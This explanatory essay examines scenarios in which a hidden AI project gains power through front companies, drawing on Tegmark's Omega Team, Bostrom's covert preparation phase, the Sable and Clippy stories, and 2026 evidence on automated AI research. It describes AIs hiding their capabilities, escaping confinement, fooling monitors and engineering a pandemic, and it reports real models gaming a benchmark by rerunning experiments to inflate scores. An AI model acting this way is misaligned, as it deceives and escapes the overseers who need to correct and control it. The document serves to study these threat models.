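# Scenarios in which a secret AI project gains power through front companies

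## What would it mean for a secret AI project to grow through front companies?

In one kind of story about artificial intelligence, a small group secretly builds an AI far more capable than any that outsiders know of. The AI writes software, designs products or trades shares. The group sells the results through ordinary-looking companies with human directors, offices and tax returns, and spends the profits on more computers, more companies and perhaps a few news outlets. Customers see what look like dozens of unrelated firms that are very good at what they do. Nobody outside the group knows that one AI does most of the work, or that the same few people own all the firms. By the time anyone finds out, the group may be too rich or too influential to stop.

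The idea appears in both fiction and serious forecasting. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a scenario in which a group called the Omega Team does roughly this, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover by an AI that first prepares covertly. Both draw on an argument about how fast AI might improve and what a lead would be worth, and both depend on the ordinary ways people hide who owns a company.

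### Fronts, shells and owners

Financial investigators use the definitions in *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group. FATF, the Financial Action Task Force, is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group is a network of national financial intelligence units. The report defines a shell company as one with no staff and no business of its own. Such a company is useful because its name can go on a share register or a bank account. FATF's head has called shell companies the "getaway car" for criminals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025).

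A front company, by contrast, is a working business that also disguises something else. If a launderette washes clothes but also passes drug money through its till, it is a front, while a foreign company that owns the launderette and exists only on paper is a shell. FATF and the Egmont Group define fronts in terms of illicit money, but an AI project's fronts might earn all their money lawfully, so the term needs to cover any firm that does real business while hiding who controls it or what it is for. A secret project would probably use fronts to earn money and shells to separate those fronts from their owner.

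FATF and the Egmont Group reviewed 106 cases of concealed ownership and found that front companies were less common than shell companies. Fronts may be rarer because somebody has to run a real business. But the collection includes only cases that investigators discovered, so it leaves out any front that went undetected. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right. If fronts are rare because real businesses are hard to run, an AI that could run one easily would make them more common.

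Both kinds of company have a beneficial owner, which FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) defines as the natural person (a human being) who ultimately owns or controls the company. The legal owner is the person named on the register, who may be a nominee, such as a spouse, cousin or business associate who holds the shares for somebody else. A person can also control a company without owning shares. For example, a lender whose loan converts into voting stock can have control, and so can someone with the power to appoint most of the senior managers.

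### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For Bostrom, it begins when a machine matches a representative adult with access to the information sources and tools of a developed country, and ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual power of humanity. Between these points, the system reaches what he calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world do.

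The length of an AI takeoff matters a good deal for front companies. Bostrom distinguishes fast takeoffs (minutes, hours or days), moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or centuries). A fast takeoff leaves no time to register a company and little reason to. In a slow one, he thinks, the news would have plenty of time to get out. He thinks a project could stay secret during a moderate takeoff, whether a government, a company or a few hackers run it. The front-company scenario therefore more or less requires a takeoff of months or years, or at least an AI that stays at a commercially useful level for that long before it advances further.

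The project ultimately stands to gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's fifth chapter, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A company can control its market, or a family can run its country, and still fall far short of this.

Bostrom argues that a fairly small lead could be enough. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to the end, and one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader finishes at month twelve, but the rival doesn't reach its own crossover until month fifteen. For those three months, the leader has a finished superintelligence while the rival still relies mainly on human effort. Bostrom thinks the leader could use this gap to disable its competitors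 for good. A six-month lead would not be unusual. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, he puts the gap between the superpowers at between one month (launching a human into space) and sixty months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads).

The example partly assumes its conclusion, because nearly all the gain comes in a burst at the end. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting section to Grace's summary, doubted that such a burst would happen. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with a better tool still does less research than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion underneath, he added that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction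 of world output. Another participant replied that the team needn't outproduce the world if it picks its target well, since a lead over the major armies might be enough. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out a similar objection, that one project could hardly produce more innovations than everyone else combined, but disputes the conclusion people draw from it.

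This disagreement matters for front companies mostly because it affects how much wealth they would need. By Christiano's numbers, they would have to grow to the size of a major national economy before a project could use them to achieve world domination. A project would need far less to secretly influence one country's industry or press.

### What there is to hide, and who hides it

A secret project can have three facts to conceal: that the AI exists, that a particular firm depends on it, and that many firms share one owner. One of these can easily be discovered while another stays hidden.

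Organisations have hidden the existence of a capability before. Academics published two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, in 1976 and 1978. It later emerged that cryptographers in British signals intelligence had known them since the early 1970s. An idea is easier to hide than an AI project, however, because it needs no data centre and has no customers. A firm can also hide its dependence on AI, even when the AI itself is famous. A translation agency does this if it advertises human translators but feeds every document to a well-known model. Common ownership can also go unnoticed in businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Large food companies buy small organic brands and keep the old packaging to preserve the brand's image. Shoppers can often look up the parent company, but a secret AI project would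 need to hide its ownership of front companies even from people who looked for it.

Different people could reveal the AI and the common ownership. Engineers and chip suppliers might reveal the AI, and staff at a front company might notice that finished work keeps arriving from a department nobody has visited. Nominees, lawyers and bankers know all or part of the ownership. A journalist who traced thirty companies to a single holding company would have exposed the common owner, but might still learn nothing about the AI and would reasonably suspect a tax dodge. According to FATF, missing ownership information helps to disguise the identity of criminals, the true purpose of an account or property, and the source or use of funds. Ownership rules likewise cover who controls a company but not who or what does its work, so a firm could truthfully answer every question about its owner and still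 hide the AI.

It also matters who is hiding the project. It could be a human team using an AI, or an AI acting for itself, possibly behind people who believe they are in charge.

Human teams leak secrets because employees fall out with their bosses, take bribes or leave for competitors. Bostrom adds that members of a group about to seize power also have to fear each other. If sixty conspirators out of a hundred can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Anyone who expects to be shut out has a motive to talk. An AI whose parts all share one aim would have neither problem, and Bostrom thinks this would make long clandestine projects easier for it. This advantage depends on the parts sharing one aim, which a given design may not achieve. Bostrom also concedes that an AI could be unusually easy to steal, because it is software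 and fits on a portable drive.

The two cases also differ in law. When a human team hides behind nominees, the firm has a real owner whom the register doesn't name, but when an AI acts for itself there may be no such owner, because FATF holds that only a natural person can be a beneficial owner. If a bank finds nobody who fits, under the FATF standard it should record the senior managing official instead, though this does not make the official the owner. The file on a front controlled by an AI could therefore be correctly completed, with a human name in it, and still not show who makes the decisions.

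Such an AI would still need people to sign documents and appear at meetings, but not all of them would have to understand the arrangement. FATF and the Egmont Group judged only about half of the lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents in their cases to be complicit, and concluded that professionals can serve these schemes through negligence or ignorance. Law enforcement agencies in some countries are more suspicious of these professionals, and it was not always clear from the case files who knew what.

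### Bostrom on project size and monitoring

In his fifth chapter, Bostrom asks how big a successful project would be, and distinguishes the group that builds an AI from the group that decides whether, when and how to build it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The US military made the decisions, under a government that answered to the voters, so control ultimately rested, at least formally, with a group much larger than the workforce. A private project could easily have several hundred engineers and only three people making the decisions. Front companies would further increase the ratio of workers to decision-makers, since most of their employees wouldn't know the project existed.

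Grace adds that the people who make decisions for the project may not be the ones who make decisions for the AI. A company might sell modified versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own goals. The AI would then be widely used without its maker controlling how. If a project instead hides its AI and runs the front companies itself, the same people make both kinds of decision.

Bostrom left open how many people it would take to build the AI. A large programme would have the advantage if the AI had many parts that needed tuning to work together. If the last step were one good idea on top of published research, a small team might manage it, and he did not rule out a lone hacker.

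Governments might notice a secret AI project because they would have reason to look for one. Bostrom expects that a government that saw an intelligence explosion coming (a very rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself) would want to nationalise any promising project on its territory. A powerful state might also go after projects abroad, by theft, bribery or force. It could keep track of the front-runner by watching the handful of best-funded projects, but to prevent all such work it would have to watch many small ones. Even then, he thinks most capable researchers would be identifiable, because they publish papers, speak at conferences and earn degrees from known departments.

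Bostrom makes an exception for projects that are secret from the outset. Such a project could use an ordinary software business as its front, and only someone with the skill to understand the code could tell what it was for. Few people have that skill, so a state could examine only a few suspects that closely. Bostrom adds that the authorities might also fail to foresee a breakthrough, or might regard the subject as disreputable.

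Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, calls this account's monitoring passage politically naive, partly because it treats technology firms as though they weren't already tied to the national security apparatus. If Carrigan is right, a large company would struggle to hide an AI from its own government, but the government might help hide it from everyone else. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2014) questions whether talent is so easy to track. Tim Berners-Lee built the World Wide Web while the leading hypertext researchers barely noticed, and the many people who wrongly believe they are making progress on general AI could make it hard to spot the few who are. As the review says, this worry is strongest if the missing piece is a modest new insight.

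Developers now train the leading AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so Bostrom's premise that AI research "requires only a personal computer" is out of date. He thought that needing so little equipment made AI research harder to monitor than the scanning and simulation of whole brains. By the same reasoning, needing so much physical capital makes a project easier to watch, and some recent proposals would have states track chip shipments and inventories. A small hidden project has to avoid needing so many chips, for example by using a much more efficient method or stealing a model.

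### Detection and attribution

When people who share an office fridge notice that somebody is taking food, they have detected the theft. Attribution means establishing who is doing it, which can take months longer or never happen. A thief who takes one slice of cheese a day may never be detected. One who takes more may be detected in the first week and still keep taking food all year, as long as everyone wrongly suspects the new intern.

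People debating hidden AI often overlook the same gap. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one commenter imagined a hedge fund that secretly develops a self-improving AI. The commenter argued that rival traders would recognise its advantage at once and that an insider-trading investigation would soon expose the fund as a lawbreaker. Rivals could plausibly detect the advantage, because they lose money to an unusually good competitor and have every reason to look. Attributing it to an AI would take much more evidence. Investigators looking for a tip-off from a company insider may find none, but that wouldn't lead them to an AI.

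Front companies widen the gap because they have to be visible to operate, with customers, a bank account and an address. FATF and the Egmont Group describe such schemes as hiding in plain sight, and warn that "visibility does not equate to transparency". Outsiders may know that a firm exists, that it is growing unusually fast and even that its ownership is unclear, but still settle on the wrong explanation, such as fraud or a foreign government's money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, raised a much larger case in the same discussion. He suggested that an AI's takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI manipulating events behind the scenes or advising one side.

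## How does the Omega Team story work, and does its starting point hold?

The prelude to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) follows a secret AI project from its first earnings to world government, with amounts and dates for much of the story. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* reprints it almost in full.

The Omega Team is a research group inside a company that sells ordinary AI products. It has nearly finished Prometheus, a system that is much worse than people at many things but very good at programming AI. Colleagues regard the team's members as likeable dreamers who are decades away from building a general AI, and the team encourages this impression. The chief executive chose the members for their idealism as well as their talent, and has warned them that powerful governments would do almost anything to stop them or steal the code.

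### The first weekend

The team starts Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, having told their families they are on a company retreat. The system designs a better version of itself in an hour, and that version designs a better one. By two in the afternoon, version 5.0 has far exceeded the team's benchmarks. By nightfall, the system has reached version 10.0, and the team thinks it is good enough to earn money.

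The Omega Team starts by earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay, such as transcribing audio or labelling images. The team's AI, Prometheus, can do about half the kinds of job acceptably. For each kind, it writes a small separate program, which the team runs on rented Amazon computers under the names of invented workers. The team earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the money on more computing.

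Tegmark's arithmetic is consistent. Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day. He also gives the return as 9 percent an hour, which compounds to about 7.9-fold growth in a day. He doesn't give the starting sum, but we can estimate it. At its peak the team makes a profit of about $1 million a day, which requires spending roughly $333,000 on computing in each eight-hour round. Friday night to Sunday night allows six doublings, or 64-fold growth, so about $5,000 would have been enough to start with.

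No market could support that rate for long. A million dollars growing eightfold a day would pass two trillion within a week. In the story the growth lasts about two days, until Mechanical Turk runs short of jobs and the team finds that it can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. (Whether the real marketplace could pay out even that much is a separate matter.)

### Why the team sells cartoons and not games

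Computer games looked like the obvious next product. The team thought Prometheus could make a hit game in a day with $1 million of computing. If the game then earned $250 million in a week, the money would have doubled eight times in eight days, a return of about 3 percent an hour.

A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks the others out of selling games. Nobody knows how Prometheus's goals might change as it redesigns itself, so they keep it in a room with no internet connection and run the programs it writes only inside a sealed, simulated computer. For transcription jobs, one audio file goes in, one text document comes out, and the simulated computer then wipes its memory. A game won't run inside a simulated computer like this because it needs full use of the player's machine. A curious player might also take the code apart and discover the simulated computer. Because of the same worry,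 the team rules out most other software, a market that Tegmark puts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The team has other reasons to avoid the stock market. New rules on derivatives limit what it can do there, and it expects to earn more by selling its own products. In the book, but not the magazine version, the team also considers trading on stolen inside information and decides the profit isn't worth the attention it could attract.

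That leaves products that are valuable, purely digital and easy for people to understand, such as films. The team begins with animation because live action would raise the question of who the actors were.

Tegmark doesn't think these precautions would work. In his fourth chapter he points out that a video file can also carry an attack, that the team would soon have too many films to screen carefully, and that Prometheus would very probably escape. So the Omegas give up their most profitable market without getting the protection they wanted. If Prometheus escaped, it could also take control of the companies the Omegas believed they owned.

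The Omegas' precautions explain why the story needs companies. Prometheus becomes superhuman within days, and a takeoff that fast would normally make companies unnecessary. But the Omegas spend years operating through them because they refuse to let Prometheus act in the world directly. Tegmark notes that a less scrupulous chief executive could have seized power much faster with new weapons. Front companies therefore make sense in a fast takeoff only if the owners are able and willing to restrain a superintelligence for years.

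### From animation to world government

Prometheus finishes its first film on the Sunday night, at a cost of most of that day's Mechanical Turk profit. The website opens the following Friday with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months. At 49 cents each, $100 million is about 200 million paid episodes a day. This tenfold rise over two months is growth of about 4 percent a day, far slower than the first weekend, when the money grew by about 700 percent a day. Prometheus can make episodes almost without limit, but sales still depend on people hearing about them and deciding to pay.

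The Omegas spend the profits on data centres around the world and then on engineering. They won't let Prometheus control robotic factories, so they hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them Prometheus's research reports. Within two years these teams build better computer hardware than anyone else, and the Omegas keep it for Prometheus. Other Omega firms sell a battery with twice the usual capacity, a cheap solar panel with twice the efficiency of its best competitors and a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Over the following years, robots replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries.

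Within a year of the launch, the Omegas also run free, ad-free news channels that lose money on purpose. The channels first win viewers' trust, and about two years after the launch of Prometheus they begin to persuade them. Political parties that adopt seven Omega slogans, among them tax cuts, free trade and smaller armies, win landslides with candidates Prometheus has picked. Whether news owners can change opinion that much is doubtful and needs its own evidence. Most of the policies in the slogans weaken governments. Finally, the Omega companies form a Humanitarian Alliance, which takes over public services until its budget dwarfs those of all governments combined.

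### What hides the project, and what people notice

Tegmark describes different cover at each stage, and different clues.

| Stage | What hides the project | What outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Invented workers, and a limit on daily earnings | Nothing |
| Animation | A story that independent producers make the films; fake suppliers in Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Siberia; spokespeople; real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus | Very fast growth; characters whose lips and gestures match every language; speculation that the company has strong AI |
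| Data centres | Shell companies with no visible link to each other; staff who think they run a commercial cloud service | "Green" data centres that run largely on solar power |
| Technology firms | Lawyers, intermediaries and stand-ins who file the patents; engineers who think the reports come from colleagues at other sites | A worldwide technology boom; a falling stock market; trading algorithms that stop working |
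| News channels | Separate owners on paper; stand-ins who buy existing channels; stories credited to citizen journalists | A gentle push towards the political centre |
| Politics | Candidates and parties with no open tie to the team | Growing support for the same seven slogans; the Alliance itself |

Outsiders notice something at every stage after Mechanical Turk. They see many successful firms but mostly don't learn that one group owns them or that one AI does the thinking. Their speculation about strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, is correct, however. Tegmark deals with this in a few sentences. The Omegas spend a small fraction of their revenue on a "fairly successful disinformation campaign" and open a smart office in Manhattan, and the suspicion stops mattering. The plot depends heavily on this working, and he gives little reason to think it would.

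A reader in 2017 might have accepted that people would stop suspecting that the Omegas used AI. Now that ordinary AI models are well known, a studio that released dozens of animated series in a month would struggle to convince anyone that it *didn't* use AI. But it could tell a simpler cover story. It could say that it used one of the well-known models and had talented editors, and hide only how much better its own system was.

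The story also depends on many people keeping quiet. The lawyers must know at least part of the ownership, and the Omegas know everything, yet nobody defects or sells the secret over the years the plan takes. Tegmark mentions that some buyers of news channels "later turned out to be controlled by the Omegas", so some of the ownership does come out, though he doesn't say when or how. In his fourth chapter he concedes that it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance even in 2017, and that progress in AI might make it harder still. He imagines armed agents raiding the headquarters and taking Prometheus for the government, or for a foreign power posing as the government.

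### Tegmark and Hanson on whether one team could pull ahead

Even perfect secrecy wouldn't help if somebody else built a Prometheus six months later. The Omegas need to stay far ahead for years. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017), quotes Tegmark's reasons for thinking this possible and finds them thin. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.)

Tegmark starts from an argument the mathematician Irving Good made in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and those could design still better ones. Tegmark compares the abilities of computers to a rising sea and treats the level needed for AI design as the critical one. Once computers pass that level, machines take over from people in driving progress, and he expects that they could then teach themselves everything else.

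Tegmark also suspects that a human-level mind is easier to build than the brain suggests. Evolution had to produce something that assembles, repairs and reproduces itself while using little energy, and an engineer doesn't have those constraints. If the takeoff then takes days, rivals have no time to copy the leader, but he agrees that other companies would catch up if it took decades. He acknowledges a major controversy over whether a takeoff would be fast and leave a single winner, and asks for humility from people who are sure that something won't happen.

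Hanson's main objection is that the story's starting point rests on suspicion rather than evidence. Technology has mostly improved gradually, and the leading team has usually had only a modest lead. He accepts that a team would stay ahead if it found a much faster way to grow and kept it secret for long enough, but we can infer little from this about how likely anyone is to find one. The closest precedent he offers for a sudden general ability is the human capacity to talk, reason and copy one another, and even with it people took roughly a million years to dominate the planet.

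He also doubts that a machine could become "smart" in general and then learn any skill from modest data. Human students mostly learn particular skills, and many can't apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. In the New Left Review, Impett complains that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulties of building such a system. He adds that many researchers would question whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Language models have since learned a great deal from this kind of text, which undermines his second complaint.

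Hanson's doubt about general learning has held up better, though not perfectly. The leading models are now good at many different things, which favours Tegmark, but their abilities are uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 points to 167. A system that had become more intelligent in general, and could apply that intelligence to any task, ought to lead in both. Developers also used enormous amounts of data and computing to reach this point, whereas Prometheus needs one room of machines and a weekend.

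### How close the leading developers are

Lee's scores come from the research group Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, up from a previous best of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By 26 November, less than three weeks later, the two companies were tied at 174 (Parekh, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI*, 2026).

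Models that anyone can download are further behind. Mantell and Stewart put the best of them six to seven months behind the top closed models on cybersecurity. In Bostrom's worked example, a six-month lead is enough for lasting dominance, but only because nearly all the progress comes in a burst at the end. Without that burst, everyone else can match the leading project's products about six months later.

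These are the modest leads Hanson would expect. However, the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so Prometheus would never appear on it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who stresses that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A hidden lead could be larger than a public one, and its size would depend largely on how much of the research the AI can do itself.

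### How much of the research AI can do

Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test close to the Omegas' Friday morning. Epoch gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model that had already learned from text. Epoch's researchers then compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

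Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so implementing an idea was hard for them, as well as coming up with one.

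Both models also inflated their scores by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better result. Their own records show that they knew this, and one described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This may matter more for the Omega story than the low scores. Prometheus goes through ten versions in a day, far too quickly for anyone to check its research. If each version overstated its progress in this way, the team could end the day with a system that was very good at appearing to improve.

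Other tests in 2026 show a similar split between work that a computer can check and work that takes judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the scientists behind the original papers rejected both results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the tests of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One new task was to design evaluations for METR to use, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. After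 its first weekend, almost all of Prometheus's work takes judgement, because it has to predict what audiences will like, choose research directions and plan the growth of a business empire.

The strongest evidence for Tegmark's view comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. That fits Tegmark's picture of better methods driving progress. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant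 contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

Mowshowitz reads the same findings as a warning that full automation may be less than a year away, because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He notes that the result surprised METR's team. Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have. Their test is also small, and a developer can give its agents vastly more computing power and use models that nobody outside has seen. I would not treat a poor score from October 2026 as good evidence about 2028.

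Still, a doubling is far short of Prometheus, which does thousands of person-years of work in its first hour. Doing one thousand person-years of work in an hour would take about two million people, if each works 2,000 hours a year. Other developers may also have sped up. METR put Anthropic's own rate at 1.9 times its earlier pace, but got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If both numbers are right, Anthropic gains on the field each year by about half a year of progress at the earlier pace. METR suspects that part of the gap comes from how it measured the models, so the real gain may be smaller. Such a lead would be worth a lot of money, but rivals would still be close enough to sell competing products.

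The evidence gives little support to an unknown team that overtakes everyone else in a weekend. A well-known developer with a growing private lead is more plausible, and the Omegas do work inside an AI company. Such a lead could be hard to see from outside. METR could examine Anthropic's only because the company gave METR's staff access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, even then, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

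## How do other scenarios tell it?

The Omega Team needs companies because its members won't let Prometheus act in the world directly. In most other stories of this kind, nobody restrains the AI for long. The AI hides its own activities, deceiving its builders first, and companies play a smaller part or none.

### Bostrom's covert preparation phase

Bostrom's sixth chapter divides an AI takeover into four phases, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* also lists. First, researchers build a "seed AI", an early system that can improve itself but leaves most of the work to its programmers. Second, the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI, and its abilities increase rapidly. The third phase is covert preparation, and the fourth is overt implementation, when the AI pursues its goals openly.

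In Bostrom's outline, the AI works out a long-term plan during covert preparation. It may hide from its programmers how capable it has become and pretend to be docile. If they have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks or hacks its way out and spreads to other machines. It earns money through "licit or illicit economic activity" and spends it on computing power, data, services and influence. For physical work, it can take over robots or persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands". Nobody catches it, and it stops hiding once it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

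Companies hardly appear in this account because Bostrom assumes that the AI is already far more intelligent than people, and has no equals, by the time covert preparation starts. He lists six "superpowers" that such a system would have, and economic productivity is the only one he puts in brackets in his diagram of the phases. An AI that can invent a decisive weapon doesn't need to build a business first, in film or any other market. Bostrom thinks that one easily influenced accomplice would probably be enough. In a scenario he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, an AI emails orders to commercial laboratories and needs one person, paid or fooled, to handle what they send back.

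Bostrom mentions slower routes, such as hijacking politics, manipulating financial markets and biasing the flow of information. The Omegas do something similar through their news channels and candidates. Bostrom says these routes would not require the AI to invent weapons but might be needlessly slow. On his account, then, front companies would mainly suit an AI that is not yet very powerful, or one that somebody is holding back.

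### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a weaker AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a fictional company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 graphics chips for sixteen hours to solve hard mathematical problems. Overnight, Sable's reasoning changes into a form that Galvanic's monitoring systems can't follow, and Sable recognises that it could accomplish more if it escaped.

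In these scenarios, the AI or the group running it first hides how capable the AI is. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when the book came out. Sable doesn't, because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". The Omegas cap their earnings on Mechanical Turk for the same reason.

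Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. Its copies start to coordinate and steal the file that contains the model. To run it unwatched, Sable obtains 2,000 chips through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. Galvanic used a hundred times as many chips for the overnight test.

Bostrom's AI would be superintelligent by this point, but Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable can't get there yet. Further training would change its goals, and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand and keep them. It therefore has to spend months getting what it needs from people. Sable replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, with a version of its own design. Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend isolated people, run scams and set up social media personas through human proxies. They also earn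 wages for remote freelance work, using AI-generated video in the interviews. Sable influences lobbyists, bribes researchers and funds questionable foreign laboratories, and a human intermediary keeps advanced robots for it in a remote barn.

The freelancers resemble the Omegas' invented workers, but Sable doesn't build a business empire. It hardly needs one, because Galvanic already serves as its front. Galvanic is a real company with real customers, and its product secretly works for Sable. Unusually, nobody in charge of Galvanic knows it is a front, so an investigator who questioned every director under oath would not uncover it.

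After about five months, Sable worries mainly about rival AIs and sabotages the companies building them. It can't reach some military laboratories, because their networks aren't connected to the internet. Sable then has a virus designed and released. The authorities arrest a researcher at a San Francisco institute, who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus at his AI's suggestion, although in the logs, the AI repeatedly warned him against it. Almost everyone blames the wrong culprit for the pandemic. Each patient needs an individual cure, which takes Sable-mini an hour to work out, so the world gives Sable-mini every graphics chip. In SuperSummary's account, nobody ever exposes Sable. Robots replace the people who have died, and eventually exposure would no longer matter.

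In the book, Sable reasons in long lists of numbers, which nobody can read. In AI in Context's forty-minute video of the story, Sable reasons in words, as current language models do, and runs as many separate copies. They argue that a dangerous scenario doesn't require a major breakthrough in design. A developer could in principle read such an AI's reasoning, which ought to make it harder for the AI to hide, but there would be far too much for people to read. The book's Sable has over a trillion thoughts in one night. If each were worth one word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. Even with a tiny fraction of that amount, the developer would have to rely on automatic monitors, so the AI would mostly have to fool those.

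### Clippy's week and U3's two years

The AI in Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) acts much faster. It emerges from an overnight experiment at a fictional company, MoogleBook. It reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy, notices that the description fits its own situation, and starts acting like Clippy. It copies itself to an outside server while the researcher in charge is asleep.

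Clippy then has to decide whether to wait or act quickly. Lying low for years or decades would improve its chances if nobody has noticed the escape, but could be fatal if somebody has, because there is only one copy. Clippy is confident but not certain that nobody has noticed, so it acts quickly. The narrator calls this reasoning "the biggest mistake it would ever make".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slow plan works nine times in ten if nobody has noticed the AI and never if somebody has, while a fast plan works six times in ten either way. The slow plan is then better whenever the chance of having been noticed is below one in three. An AI that is nearly sure it hasn't been noticed should therefore wait, unless the delay itself would lose it a lot. Clippy also has this reason to hurry, since it counts every moment of delay as lost reward. Whether a hidden AI would use companies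 therefore depends on how much it minds waiting, as well as on what it can do.

Clippy considers earning money legitimately, as an outsourcing company or by trading shares, but rejects both as too slow. Instead, it steals several hundred million dollars by exploiting a flaw in a cryptocurrency and spends the money on cloud computing at $50 million an hour. It buys through resellers and human go-betweens, and uses a synthetic face on video calls with sales staff.

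The theft happens on a Friday, and by Saturday the currency's traders and developers have found the flaw. On Monday, an AI at a government laboratory flags strange movements in markets and social media and urges its staff to hit the emergency switch. The staff rerun the analysis in case it is a false alarm, and Clippy has the laboratory destroyed before they finish. A few people realise what they are facing only on Wednesday, when they connect the thefts and the cloud purchases with a new network of hacked computers. By then, five days after the theft, Clippy has about a billion machines.

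Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) takes place over a much longer period. An AI called U3 automates research inside the company that made it. People worry about its aims and can't understand its internal reasoning, but the company presses on because of intense commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 acts cooperatively while it develops its own goals, and once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure.

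U3 starts out with computers that its developer has already paid for, while Clippy has to steal computing power and the Omegas have to earn the money for it. An AI in U3's position needs outside income mainly if it wants machines that its developer can't switch off. Clymer's setting also fits the evidence on AI research better than Tegmark's weekend breakthrough does.

### Earlier fiction

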